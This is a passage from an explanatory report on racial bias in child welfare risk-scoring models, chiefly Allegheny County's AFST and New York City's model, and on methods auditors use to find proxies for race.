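The county has built another model that avoids this problem. It uses the model to decide how much support to offer families with newborns through its Hello Baby program. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) describes the model's 59 inputs as "universal", meaning that they come from records covering all families. Hello Baby shows that the county has considered the issue and can build a model that avoids it. But the program scores families for a different purpose, so it does not prove that the AFST would work as well with the same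 restriction.

### What happened when auditors removed records

The auditors measured what a group of records contributed by removing it from the training data, refitting the model and calculating the AUC on the test data. They followed the developers' procedure, which fits LASSO models with increasingly strong penalties on the weights, then selects the most heavily penalized model whose AUC is within one standard error of the best. The developers had therefore already accepted slightly less accuracy for a simpler model.

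The model's AUC was 0.739 with all the records. It fell to 0.737 when either the juvenile probation data or the "ever in" variables were removed alone, which means the model put about two more pairs of children in every 1,000 in the wrong order. Removing behavioral health data made a similarly small difference, and removing all three groups at once lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

The baseline of 0.739 is lower than the 0.76 the developers reported for Version 2. The auditors used slightly different data and left the details of the retraining to a separate extended analysis. Their results are more useful for comparing their models than for judging the county's exact model.

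AUC is also a limited test of how useful the records are, because it covers the whole ranking, while the county mostly cares about who ends up at the top. Only about one household in six has a juvenile probation record, so most of the pairs of children that AUC compares do not involve one. But among families with such a record, removing probation data cut the share labeled high risk by over 10 percent. A more relevant test would compare how many of the children later removed from their homes are flagged as high risk with and without the records.

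Still, a loss of 0.002 is very small, which supports the ACLU's main argument. If several models use different records but are about equally accurate, no one can choose among them by accuracy. Someone has to decide whether a years-old juvenile record should count against a family, and the ACLU argues that this is a policy decision even when a developer makes it. The ACLU cites a footnote in the report on Version 1, in which the developers called their threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary" and said they had reached it by trial and error. That threshold could have determined whether a family's diagnoses or benefits history counted at all.

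The county said it wanted to base decisions on as much information as possible. That is reasonable when a missed case could mean a child's death, and even a tiny improvement in ranking could matter to a few children among thousands. But it burdens the families whose records supply the information, and the ACLU's results suggest that these particular records barely improve the ranking.

Removing the "ever in" variables also had a small effect on the racial gap. The auditors applied the high-risk protocol to the test data and looked at referrals with five or more people. The full model recommended investigating 47.4 percent of these referrals for Black households and 30 percent for others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the "ever in" variables, the gap was 15.6 points.

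One reason is that only six of the 25 jail and probation variables on Version 2's published list are "ever in" variables. The others record things such as how many months a parent spent in jail in the past year or whether the child is on probation now. If the lifetime "ever in" variables are removed, some of their weight can shift to these. The list also has 20 variables from birth records, as well as counts of earlier referrals and case openings. Some of the remaining gap may come from real differences in risk, and some from the household scoring rule.

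An agency could drop its "ever in" variables, the records that critics object to most strongly, with little loss. This would spare people from carrying some old records forever, but it is unlikely to make the agency's recommendations much more equal.

### One score for the whole household

The developers set the limits of the 20 score bands using children referred between 2010 and 2014. A child who scored 20 in 2021 therefore had a predicted probability as high as those of the top 5 percent of that older group. If the mix of reported families changes, or their records become longer, more than 5 percent of new referrals can score 20.

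Using only the highest score in the household also affects the result. The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the youngest. Under the county's rules, the whole family is high risk because one child scores at least 18 and the referral includes a child under 16. The screener does not learn which child's score caused this. The county could instead have shown all three scores, or only the score of the child named as the victim.

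The county has good reasons to use the highest score. Its policy of assessing every child on a referral predates the AFST, and its documentation calls the choice of which child to label as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". If the 15-year-old is in danger, it hardly matters that the caller was worried about someone else. In Version 2's test data, the high-risk protocol flagged about a quarter of referrals, including a little over half of those in which a child was later removed.

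However, under this rule a family has as many chances to be flagged as it has children. In an invented example, a Black child has an 18 percent chance of a high-risk score, any other child has a 12 percent chance, and every family has three children whose scores are independent. The chance that none of the three is high risk is 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82, or about 55 percent, for a Black family and 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or about 68 percent, for another family. The rule therefore flags about 45 percent of Black families and 32 percent of the others, a gap of 13 points, compared with 6 points between individual children.

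Siblings' scores are correlated because siblings usually share parents, an address and much of their history. If all three children always had the same score, the household figures would stay at 18 and 12 percent. The real effect is smaller than it would be if their scores were independent, but it is hard to tell by how much without the children's individual scores.

In the example, the rule widens the gap between Black families and others in percentage points but slightly narrows it as a ratio. Black children are 1.5 times as likely as other children to be rated high risk, while Black households are about 1.4 times as likely as other households. The percentage-point gap is more relevant to how many extra families face a recommendation to investigate.

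Family size can also add to the gap. If every child has a 15 percent chance of a high-risk score, and the scores are again independent, the rule flags 28 percent of two-child families and 39 percent of three-child families. A group with more children per referral would then have a larger share of its families flagged, even if its children were no riskier.

The ACLU compared children's own scores with household scores. Black and other children were about equally common at most individual scores, but not at 1 and 20. When the ACLU gave each household the highest score of any child in it, scores rose for everyone, but more for Black households. The difference was largest at a score of 20. Under the full protocol, which also takes the children's ages into account, 33 percent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households.

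Household size does not fully explain this difference, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children. Size could still account for part of it, since the auditors did not know the total number of people in each home. Their definition of a Black household may also matter, because a referral that names more people is more likely to include at least one Black person and also more likely to include a high-scoring child.

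A household's highest score also determines whether it qualifies for the low-risk protocol, which the county has widened since 2019. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that the protocol now covers households in which no child scores above 12 and every child is at least 7 years old. Scores of 12 or lower make up 12 of the 20 bands, or 60 percent of children in the original ranking. If siblings' scores were independent, 60 percent of one-child families would meet the score limit, but only 22 percent of three-child families would. The ACLU found that Black households were more likely than others to score above 10, so the protocol probably helps other families more often.

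The developers mostly tested the AFST on individual children's scores, although screeners see only household scores. When the ACLU tested it at the household level, some versions of the test gave a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences. A measure of how well the scores rank children across racial groups was also worse for Black people. An agency therefore needs to test the household score, after applying all the rules, to know how its tool affects families.

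### New York City and the use of neighborhoods

Few other agencies have opened their models to outsiders as Allegheny County did, but some details of New York City's model, which predicts severe harm to children already under investigation, have become public. An early description of it included race. Weiner and Chor (2019), in *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services*, listed about 200 predictors, among them the child's race, county and community district. (A community district is one of the areas into which the city divides each borough for local planning. Each borough is also a county.)

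The version that The Markup later described has 279 variables. It does not use race explicitly, but it does use the family's borough, community district and zoning area. The city's child welfare agency, ACS, acknowledged in its internal audit that variables such as geography may act as "partial proxies for race".

Neighborhood can become a proxy for race because New York is segregated. Two families with the same number of children and the same history with ACS can get different scores if one lives in Brownsville, a very poor part of Brooklyn, and the other lives in a wealthier district. If the agency recorded more severe harm in Brownsville in the years used to train the model, the Brownsville family can get a higher score for its address alone. If Black families are more likely to live in districts that raise the score, their average score rises too. "My neighborhood alone makes me more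 likely to be abusive or neglectful?" asked Joyce McMillan, who runs an advocacy group for parents.

A parent cannot easily change the family's address, and it describes the neighbors as much as the family, though it may still carry useful information, such as violence or bad housing that the family's own records miss. People in the Pittsburgh area raised similar objections in a study that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarizes. The study held discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, and one of their demands was that such models not use ZIP codes. Version 2 of the AFST does not list the ZIP code as an input, but the poverty rate of the family's area also depends on where the family lives.

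New York's model also differs from Allegheny's in using more of the caseworkers' judgments. Weiner and Chor's list includes 19 safety factors and the results of a risk assessment. Defector, an online magazine, names some of the inputs more specifically: the state of the home, the family's "financial resource management", and whether a parent is unable or unwilling to provide food, clothing, shelter or medical care. These inputs can identify a child who is hungry or living in a dangerous apartment, but they can also raise a family's score because the family is poor. If caseworkers judge the same home more harshly when the family is Black, that judgment becomes an input to the model.

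Like Allegheny County, New York City gives each investigation the score of its highest-scoring child, according to *LL35* (2024), the city's annual disclosure of its algorithms. ACS can give its extra review to only about 6 percent of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year, so a few points for a neighborhood can determine whether a family near the cutoff gets that review.

The published accounts show that the model uses a likely proxy for race, but not how much this raises Black families' scores. They don't give the shares of Black families and other families that the model selects, or compare its results with and without the geographic variables. Defector quotes the internal audit as finding "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which ACS attributes partly to real differences and partly to bias.

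An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that the agency's audits check whether the model performs similarly for every racial group and makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. The second check could reveal an effect of geography if Black children scored higher than white children with the same history, but it would not reveal whether the histories themselves were fair. According to Vice, ACS has also argued that the model is less biased than caseworkers' discretion. Even if that is true, it does not show how the model compares with a version without the neighborhood variables.

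## What does a model learn from past reports and removals?

Child welfare agencies have records of the children someone reported, the smaller number they investigated, and the still smaller number they took into care, but not of every child who suffers abuse or neglect. These records depend on people's decisions, from the neighbor who calls to the judge who orders a removal. A model trained on them learns how often such decisions happened in the past. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the AFST, write that it may be impossible to determine true maltreatment rates, and that critics have a valid concern that the tool may be predicting how institutions respond to a family. They therefore also compared the scores with hospital records.

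### When the records catch one group more often

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 Black children and 100 of 1,000 white children suffer maltreatment. The agency records 60 of the cases among Black children and 40 of those among white children. A model trained on these records learns a risk of 6 percent for Black children and 4 percent for white children, although the true risk is 10 percent for both. This is label bias, in which recorded maltreatment differs from actual maltreatment by an amount that depends on race.

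Small disparities at each step can compound into a larger one. If a case involving a Black child is 15 percent more likely to get through each of three steps (report, investigation and removal), it is about 52 percent more likely to get through all three, because 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.52.

More data would not help, because a larger sample would only make the 6 and 4 percent more precise. A calibration check would not help either, as in the jail booking example. The agency could recover the true risk by dividing 6 by 0.6 and 4 by 0.4, but only if it knew what share of cases it misses in each group. It could not learn that from the records alone, because they would also show 6 and 4 percent if 15 percent of Black children and 10 percent of white children suffered maltreatment and the agency recorded 40 percent of cases in both groups.

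Leaving race out of the model would reduce the error in the first scenario but not remove it, because proxies for race would restore part of it.

### Which outcomes the county could have predicted

The developers of the AFST wanted to predict the harm a child would suffer if nobody intervened, which they called latent risk. To measure it, they would have needed data on children who had been reported and whom the county then left alone for two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services compares this with hospital readmission models, which developers can build from data on patients who received no care after discharge. No such data exist in child welfare. The county had investigated about half of the children, and its staff's actions partly determined what happened to them afterwards.

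The developers therefore looked for a recorded event that came close. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are the most objective choice, but there were too few. Only 21 children had a referral between April 2010 and February 2015 and then died or nearly died more than 50 days later. Staff had screened out 10 of them. The developers also considered substantiation, an investigator's finding that the allegation is true, but it did not have a very meaningful definition for the less severe neglect referrals that make up most of the county's work. That left two events, a new referral after a screen-out and a removal after a screen-in, and Version 1 had a model for each.

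The re-referral model did not last. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, a high score could mean that a child was in a custody dispute or that people kept calling about the same problem. Screening staff often did not see the high-scoring calls as needing investigation. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), the developers' own account of building the tool, adds that the county's leaders never supported this model. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania also widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and referrals rose. The model was trained on earlier referrals, so it could not account for the increase.

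Race was another reason not to predict re-referral. The developers wrote that a model predicting further referrals tends to over-represent Black children, because the initial referral is the most racially disproportionate step in the pathway. This argument is incomplete on its own, because if Black children really were in that much more danger, a target with a large racial gap would be the right one. It becomes persuasive alongside the other evidence that re-referral was a poor sign of harm, including the hospital comparison, where the re-referral scores added nothing to the removal scores. Predicting re-referral would have given the county a wider racial gap and little information about danger.

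### What predicting removal fixes and what it leaves

Removal has advantages over re-referral as the outcome a model predicts. An angry ex-partner can cause a referral with a phone call, but a removal requires a court order. Chouldechova and colleagues considered removal a good proxy for severe maltreatment, and they also chose it because screeners do not decide who goes into foster care. If the model had predicted something that screeners control, they could have made its predictions come true just by following them. Investigators influence removals, but they never see the score.

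A model that predicts removals is still predicting a decision, and Chouldechova and colleagues list this among the tool's open problems as "target variable bias". If reporting, screening and investigation differ by race, they write, the target may track severe maltreatment more closely for some groups than for others. They consider the problem arguably smaller than in criminal justice, where models predict arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. That may be right, since a removal normally needs a judge's approval, but they don't measure it.

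Reporting also affects the target indirectly. The model predicts removal at any time in the two years after a referral, so a removal that follows a later call counts too. The county has three chances to step in for a child whose neighbors call three times in those two years, but only one for a child in the same danger whose neighbors call once. Dropping the re-referral model took callers' decisions out of the target's definition, but those decisions still influence which children are removed.

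An investigation can also change the outcome. If a visit leads to treatment for a mother's addiction and her son stays safely at home, the data show a child who was not removed, just as they do for a child who was never in danger. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) points out that a standard model will therefore underestimate the risk of leaving such families alone. Its analysis used child welfare data to predict a new referral within six months. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports estimated re-referral rates from those data of 30 percent if staff screened out every child and 20 percent if they screened in every child.

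Suppose that in each of two groups, 30 percent of families are re-referred if left alone and 20 percent if investigated. If an agency investigates 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, their re-referral rates will be 24 and 26 percent. The first group will look slightly safer only because the agency investigated more of it. Version 1's re-referral model avoided this error because it covered only children whose referrals staff had screened out.

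### A target chosen because it was easy to predict

The Allegheny developers at least argued that removal was worth predicting. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a national model in Latin America whose target had a weaker justification. Their organization, Eticas, audited the model in 2019 and 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, and the 2026 account does not name the country. The model scores 3.9 million children and is supposed to find those whose rights are at risk, but it predicts entry into a protection program that separates a child from the family. The auditors found that this target was chosen over four others because the model could predict it best.

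An agency's past behavior may well be easier to predict from government files than harm the agency never noticed. The model's AUC of 0.94 doesn't measure how well it identifies children in danger whose cases never reached the agency. Children with a relative who had been involved with the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. The auditors acknowledge that some of this difference may reflect real risk that runs in families, but they also see a loop in which one contact with the agency raises the predicted risk for everyone related to the child.

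The records distorted scores in both directions. Indigenous children were about 1.3 times as likely as others to get a high-risk prediction, even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Foreign children got fewer high-risk predictions than citizens, probably in part because many migrants have no national identification number and so leave few records. The auditors thought it plausible that the foreign children were in more danger.

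### How unfair investigations can make a group look safer

The model also cannot learn from removals about families the county never investigated. For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues used the 45,801 investigated records from a set of 82,211, each covering one child on one referral between April 2010 and July 2014. For the other 44 percent, nobody knows whether an investigation would have ended in removal. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which uses county data from the same years, notes that findings and offers of services are missing for the same reason.

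The AFST has to score every referral, including those that staff would otherwise have screened out. The developers can check its scores for some of these children, because people call about them again and the county then investigates. Chouldechova and colleagues report that their models still worked well on these children in preliminary tests, but they also say that these tests are far from enough. Children who prompt a second call soon after the first are unlikely to be typical of those whom staff screen out.

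Selective labels can lower a group's learned risk as well as raise it. Suppose 300 Black and 300 white children have identical database records. The screener learns more from the phone call, and can divide the children of each race into three equal groups by whether the allegations are serious, moderate or minor. An investigation would end in removal for 30 percent of the children with serious allegations, 10 percent with moderate ones and 2 percent with minor ones, an average of 14 percent for both races.

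Now suppose the screener is biased and investigates every Black family, but investigates white families only when the allegation is serious or moderate. Of the 200 white children she sends for investigation, 40 (20 percent) are removed, compared with 42 of the 300 Black children (14 percent). A model trained on the investigated children estimates a higher risk for white children with these records than for Black children.

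Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this "bias reversal" and prove that it holds under fairly general conditions. The risk a model learns for a group is the group's true average plus the extra risk the decision-maker could see in the cases she selected. In the example, that extra risk is 6 points for white children and zero for Black children. When she lowers the threshold for one group, she adds cases that look less serious to her than those already selected, so the average risk among that group's selected cases falls. The proof requires that she apply a lower threshold to one group, that she know something relevant that is missing from the data, and that the outcome be visible only for the cases she selects.

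They illustrated the result with police records from New York City's stop-and-frisk program, which contain over 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They deleted some of the searches to simulate police forces with varying bias against Black pedestrians, then trained a model on the rest. When the simulated police were more biased, the model placed fewer Black people in the riskier half.

The direction changes if the developers choose a different target or sample. Rambachan and Roth show that a model inherits the bias if it predicts the decision itself, or if its developers count everyone the decision-maker passed over as a negative. Applied to the 600 children, the options look like this:

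| What the model predicts | Children in the data | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Investigated only | 14% | 20% |
| Removal, with uninvestigated children counted as "not removed" | All | 14% | 13% |
| The screener's decision to investigate | All | 100% | 67% |
| Removal, if officials remove Black children 1.5 times as often in the same circumstances | Investigated only | 21% | 20% |

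The last row departs from Rambachan and Roth's main assumption that the outcome is free of bias. That assumption is reasonable for contraband, because a person either has it or doesn't. A removal depends partly on the child's situation and partly on another official decision. If investigators and judges are harsher toward Black families, the learned risk rises again. With these numbers, the two kinds of unfair treatment almost cancel out, so the model learns hardly any racial difference even though the system treated Black families worse at both steps.

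Real agencies may not be so evenly balanced. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) compared Black and white children in Michigan with the same potential for future maltreatment, measured by whether a new investigation would follow within six months if the child stayed at home. Staff screened in the Black children's calls about 8 percent more often, and investigators placed screened-in Black children in foster care about 50 percent more often. The additional investigations would have lowered the removal rate among investigated Black children by only about 7 percent, even if none had ended in removal. A model trained on Michigan's removals would therefore probably overstate Black children's risk relative to white children's.

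Allegheny County's data support the same conclusion, though the cause is less certain. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a close copy of Version 1 on investigated referrals. Among children who scored 20, 50 percent of Black children and 30 percent of white children were later removed. If the main distortion had been that Black families were investigated on weaker evidence, Black children should have been removed less often than white children with the same score. Their higher removal rate could reflect harsher removal decisions, dangers that the records missed, or both.

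These effects are harder to predict in a race-blind model. If its inputs identify race perfectly, Rambachan and Roth's results still hold. If they identify race only partly, the model spreads the effect of biased screening over everyone with similar records, which can widen or narrow the racial gap. A developer who knows that past screening was biased therefore still cannot say which group the model favors.

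### How one report can lead to the next

Past reports are inputs to the model as well as the source of its target. Suppose a neighbor in Pittsburgh calls about a boy in late April and a screener closes the referral. In June, a teacher calls about the same boy. Version 2's inputs include whether the child has any earlier referral and how many he has had in the past 90, 365 and 548 days. If the neighbor alleged poor physical care, another input counts that too. The neighbor's call can therefore affect the June score in several ways, and the published descriptions don't limit these inputs to referrals that the county investigated. An investigation can also affect other inputs, such as recent case openings, founded allegations and time in foster care.

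The county's files are also more complete for neglect than for abuse. State law requires the county to delete data on abuse and severe neglect referrals after a certain time, so the early years of the training data contain fewer of these referrals. Most of the remaining history is neglect, the category over which screeners have the most discretion.

Using past reports and removals as inputs can create a feedback loop. A report creates a record, the record raises the family's next score, the higher score makes an investigation more likely, and the investigation creates more records. Two families with equally safe homes could get increasingly different scores because a neighbor is quick to report one of them.

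Before launch, the county's ethics reviewers, Dare and Gambrill (2017), called the racial disparities in the data "potentially reinforcing" in *Ethical Analysis*. They compared them with police searches, where a history of unjustified stops can make a young Black man look riskier and lead to more stops. They thought the AFST was less vulnerable because a high score leads to a home visit, which is meant to find out whether the child is in danger and to help if so, and which can correct the score's mistake. In support, they cited an earlier finding from the county. For children under seven, screeners had to check on the family before deciding, and they leaned toward screening out Black children. They leaned toward screening in older Black children, for whom this check wasn't required. The two age groups differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that more information can reduce a disparity.

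Their argument is stronger for the current decision than for the next one. A visit that clears a family adds no founded allegation and opens no case, but the referral that prompted it still counts as an earlier referral if the family is reported again. The visit itself is also a burden, and the developers acknowledge that investigations can harm families.

The loop's strength depends on each step in it. By design, reports become records, and the tool uses those records in the next score. It is less clear how much one more referral raises a score, because the published list of inputs omits their weights, which the county provides on request. Past referrals probably raise scores overall.

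In 11,157 referrals after the tool's launch, Chouldechova and colleagues found that staff screened out fewer families as scores rose. The share screened out fell sharply at 18, the score at which investigation became the default. Families who score 17 and 18 should be much alike, so the drop is good evidence that the tool itself changed decisions. But supervisors overrode almost one in four of the investigations that were meant to be mandatory, and decisions followed the screeners' own ratings of risk and safety more closely than the score. Scores can also affect investigations without widening the racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps in screening, case openings and removals narrowed after the county introduced the tool.

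The most doubtful part is whether an investigation leads to more reports. Critics suspect that it does, because families involved with an agency have more professionals watching them, which researchers call surveillance bias. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) studied notes from a Midwestern child welfare agency and concluded that caseworkers over-surveil parents. However, the families in the notes were already heavily involved with the system, and the notes don't show how many new referrals the surveillance caused.

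Other studies have tried to measure surveillance bias. *Surveillance bias in child maltreatment* used 825,763 national records and found that less than 10 percent of new reports in the three years after a first one came only from mental health and social service providers, whose work might lead them to notice more. Even if every one of those reports was due to surveillance, the total would be only about 11 percent higher than without it. That bound leaves out reports from other people, such as a teacher who becomes more watchful after a caseworker phones the school. In *Estimating Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting During Home Visiting Program Involvement*, Holland, Esserman and colleagues (2022) attributed 25.6 percent of investigated reports to surveillance among families with young children in a home visiting program, which would raise the total by about a third. Regular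 home visits over months expose a family to much more observation than one investigation does, so this figure is probably too high for most families investigated because of the AFST.

In Allegheny County, 45 percent of children whom staff had investigated had a new referral within two years, compared with 53 percent of those screened out. The investigations may not have caused this gap, because the two groups differed from the start. The estimates of 20 and 30 percent from Coston and colleagues' data are meant to allow for such differences, but they depend on the assumption that the data capture everything important the screener knew. Bias reversal depends on the assumption that the screener knew something important that the data leave out.

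National evidence suggests that investigations may have little effect on later reports. Some states now give lower-risk reports a lighter response instead of a formal investigation. In *Differential Response in Child Welfare*, Keo analyzed 15.7 million reports from 2004 to 2019 and found that the lighter response did not, on average, make another report within three years more likely. If investigations prevented many later reports, replacing some investigations should have increased them.

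On this evidence, the feedback loop in Allegheny County probably depends more on case openings and findings, which an investigation produces directly, than on extra phone calls. Extra reporting raises the ratio of reports about Black families to reports about white families if Black families have more contact with agencies to begin with, or if each contact leads to more reports about them. If surveillance instead raised reports by a tenth for both groups, the ratio would stay the same, although the absolute gap would grow.

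The loop can also change the model's weights, but only when developers retrain it. Version 2 learned from outcomes up to July 31, 2016, and the county launched the tool that August. No score had influenced the decisions in its training data, so any bias in those data came from people. A version trained on later years would learn partly from children the county investigated because an earlier version had given them high scores.

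## How can auditors find proxies inside a model?

Auditors can search a model's inputs and weights for proxies without first deciding whether removals are a fair measure of danger. Some methods need only the input records and each person's race. Others also need the model's weights, the data to refit it, or a theory of how race affects people's records.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Where researchers have tried it |
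|---|---|---|
| Predict race from the inputs | Input records and race | Employment, credit and income data |
| Split the score gap by input | Input records, race and weights | AFST, in part |
| Remove records and refit | Training data, including outcomes | AFST |
| Compare near-identical cases | Scored cases, or the weights | AFST |
| Fit the model with race | Training data, including outcomes and race | New York court data; AFST, in part |
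| Search for proxy use | Weights or code, input records and race | Police risk scores |
| Draw a causal diagram | A defensible account of what causes what | University admissions |

### Predicting race from the inputs

Suppose an auditor has an agency's records but not its model. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, propose trying to predict each person's race from the other inputs. They measure success with the balanced error rate, which averages the errors for the two groups:

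balanced error rate = (share of Black households classed as other + share of other households classed as Black) / 2

The balanced error rate is the average of the error rates for each group, so random guessing gives 50 percent and perfect prediction gives 0. Without this averaging, an auditor who always guessed "white" in a county where 90 percent of families are white would have an error rate of only 10 percent. In the jail example, an auditor who classed every household with a booking as Black would be wrong about 35 percent of Black households and 40 percent of the others, a balanced error rate of 37.5 percent.

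American employment regulators treat a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is below 80 percent of another's. Feldman and colleagues prove that a model could break this rule only if someone can predict race from its inputs with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8. Here β is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets the favorable outcome, which for a risk score is avoiding a flag. If an agency flags every household with a booking, 35 percent of Black households and 60 percent of the others avoid a flag, a ratio of 0.58. The threshold is then 45.6 percent, well above the auditor's error rate of 37.5 percent.

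The 80 percent rule is hard to apply to child welfare because the result depends on which outcome the auditor counts. By the ACLU's figures, 67 percent of Black households and 80 percent of other households avoid the AFST's high-risk label. The ratio is 0.84, so the tool passes. But Black households are 1.65 times as likely to get the label, so the tool fails if the auditor counts labels instead. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of reference sheets on methods for reducing bias, lists employment, credit and income data for the original experiments, and in those settings it is usually obvious which outcome to count.

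*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a high balanced error rate can also hide a large disparity, especially when an agency selects few people. Suppose New York's model selected 8 percent of Black families and 4 percent of others for extra review. Guessing race from that selection would give a balanced error rate of 48 percent, close to the 50 percent of a coin toss, even though Black families were twice as likely to be selected.

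The main limitation of testing whether inputs predict race is that the test doesn't examine the model. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* calls an input's ability to predict race its "capacity" and distinguishes this from the model's use of the input. A ZIP code can predict race very well and still have a weight of zero. With hundreds of inputs, auditors will nearly always find some capacity. The paper also warns against "proxy fishing", in which an auditor tries so many measures of association that almost any input could be called a proxy.

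An auditor who fails to predict race from a model's inputs may only have used a weak method. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, 2023) points out that correlations can miss interactions between inputs. For example, two types of record can each be equally common among Black households and other households, yet together reveal race if Black households usually have both or neither and other households usually have exactly one.

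For a model like the AFST, the most useful version of this test may be the simplest, an ordinary linear regression of race on the model's inputs. If the model is linear, the regression's R-squared is the share of race's direct effect that the model still captures through proxies when developers leave race out.

### Splitting the score gap by input

An auditor who also has the model's weights can work out how much each input adds to the gap between the groups' average scores. In a linear model, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its average for Black households and for others. The contributions add up exactly to the gap.

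In this illustration, the jail and probation shares are the AFST's, and everything else is invented:

| Record | Weight | Black households | Other households | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any jail booking | +4 points | 65% | 40% | 1.00 points |
| Any juvenile probation | +8 points | 27% | 9% | 1.44 points |
| Private insurance paid for the birth | −3 points | 20% | 45% | 0.75 points |
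| Total | | | | 3.19 points |

Probation contributes most to the gap here, although fewer households have a probation record than a jail record and the racial difference is smaller. Private insurance lowers scores, but it still widens the gap because fewer Black households have it.

Version 2 of the AFST uses logistic regression, so its weights add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a removal happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The split is exact for average log-odds but not for average probabilities, because the same weight changes the probability by different amounts depending on the child's starting risk. Adding 1 to the log-odds can raise a child's risk from 5 to 12 percent, or from 50 to 73 percent. Log-odds are a reasonable scale for the AFST because it only ranks children, and log-odds and probabilities put them in the same order. But the split does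 not apply to the share of households that the tool flags, which depends on who is close to the cutoff and on the highest-scoring child in each home.

When inputs are closely related, the separate result for each one can be meaningless. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* reports that in its model of community crime, one combination of terms varied 14.5 times as much as the model's final predictions, because other terms canceled most of that variation. An auditor who splits the gap among the inputs of such a model might assign 10 points to one record and minus 9 to another. It is safer to report a single total for related records, such as everything about jail.

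The split also doesn't separate out any part of a weight that stands in for race, so the 1.00 points for jail bookings would include any such part. For the AFST, the two inputs to this calculation are the ACLU's comparison of how common each record is in Black and other households, and the weights, which the county gave the auditors.

### Removing a record and refitting

Removing a record and refitting the model can badly understate a proxy, even though it seems a more direct test. Suppose a model uses two jail records that nearly always occur together, with a correlation of 0.9. Each record adds 3 points to predicted risk, and each is present for 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others. Together they create a gap of 1.5 points in average predicted risk between the two groups.

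Suppose a model gives two closely correlated records 3 points each, and together they produce a racial gap of 1.5 points in the average score. If an auditor removes one record and refits the model, the other takes over most of its weight. By the omitted-variable formula, the remaining record's weight rises from 3 to 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 points, so the gap falls only to about 1.4. The same happens if the auditor removes the other record instead. Each record therefore seems to account for only 5 percent of the gap, although removing both eliminates it.

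The ACLU reduced this problem by removing whole groups of records, such as everything from juvenile probation. But jail, birth and child welfare records remained in the model, so the small changes the ACLU found are weak evidence that the removed records were not proxies. They are much better evidence that the county could drop those records with little loss of accuracy.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes an alternative that Philip Adler and co-authors developed. The auditor obscures whatever in the inputs could serve as a proxy for race, then measures how much accuracy the model loses. In the example, this would affect both jail records at once. The method works only if the auditor's algorithms can learn how the proxies relate to the other inputs.

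### Comparing near-identical cases

An auditor can also compare the scores of people whose inputs match except for one record. The ACLU used such matches, both in the older training data and among referrals from early 2021, to find that a behavioral health history adds zero to three points.

The same record can move children by different numbers of bands because the AFST's 20 bands contain equal numbers of children rather than equal ranges of risk. A record that adds 0.3 to the log-odds raises a child at 10 percent risk to 13 percent, which is three bands higher if each band in that range is 1 percentage point wide. The same record raises a child at 25 percent risk to 31 percent, but the child stays in the top band if that band covers everything above 20 percent.

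An auditor who has the model's weights can change a record and recalculate the score. Using real cases rules out impossible combinations, such as a father who spent 30 days in jail last year but has never been in jail.

Matching isolates the effect of one record, but related records often occur together. A parent who has ever been in jail is more likely to have been there recently and to have had an earlier child welfare case. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* distinguishes setting one input to a new value from observing people who already have that value, since only the second includes the differences in related records. The matched difference therefore usually understates the gap in scores between parents with and without a jail history. To estimate a racial gap from it, the auditor also needs to know how common the record is in each racial group.

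Auditors can't find proxies by comparing the scores of a Black child and a white child who match on every input. A model that excludes race will always give both children the same score, however strong its proxies are.

### Fitting the model with race

Comparing a model's weights with and without race shows how far the other inputs stand in for race. Pope and Sydnor's method goes a step further and scores everyone with race held at its average:

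score = a + bX + c × (average of R)

In the jail example, including race lowers the weight on a booking from 6.75 points to 6, so 11 percent of the original weight was a proxy for race. The share is 23 percent for criminal history in Yang and Dobbie's hypothetical court model. If half the households in the jail example are Black, every household gets the same 1.5 points for race. Predicted risk is then 13.5 percent with a booking and 7.5 percent without one, and the gap between the groups' averages falls from 1.7 points to 1.5.

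According to Yang and Dobbie, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission controlled for race and county when it estimated the weights for a proposed risk scale, then left both out of the scale. Auditors could use Allegheny County's test of the AFST with and without race to look for proxies if they had the weights from both versions.

LASSO weights can be unstable, so auditors of a model like the AFST should compare groups of weights, or the gap in predictions. LASSO also shrinks the weight on race itself, which shifts some of race's effect back to the proxies unless the auditor exempts race from the penalty.

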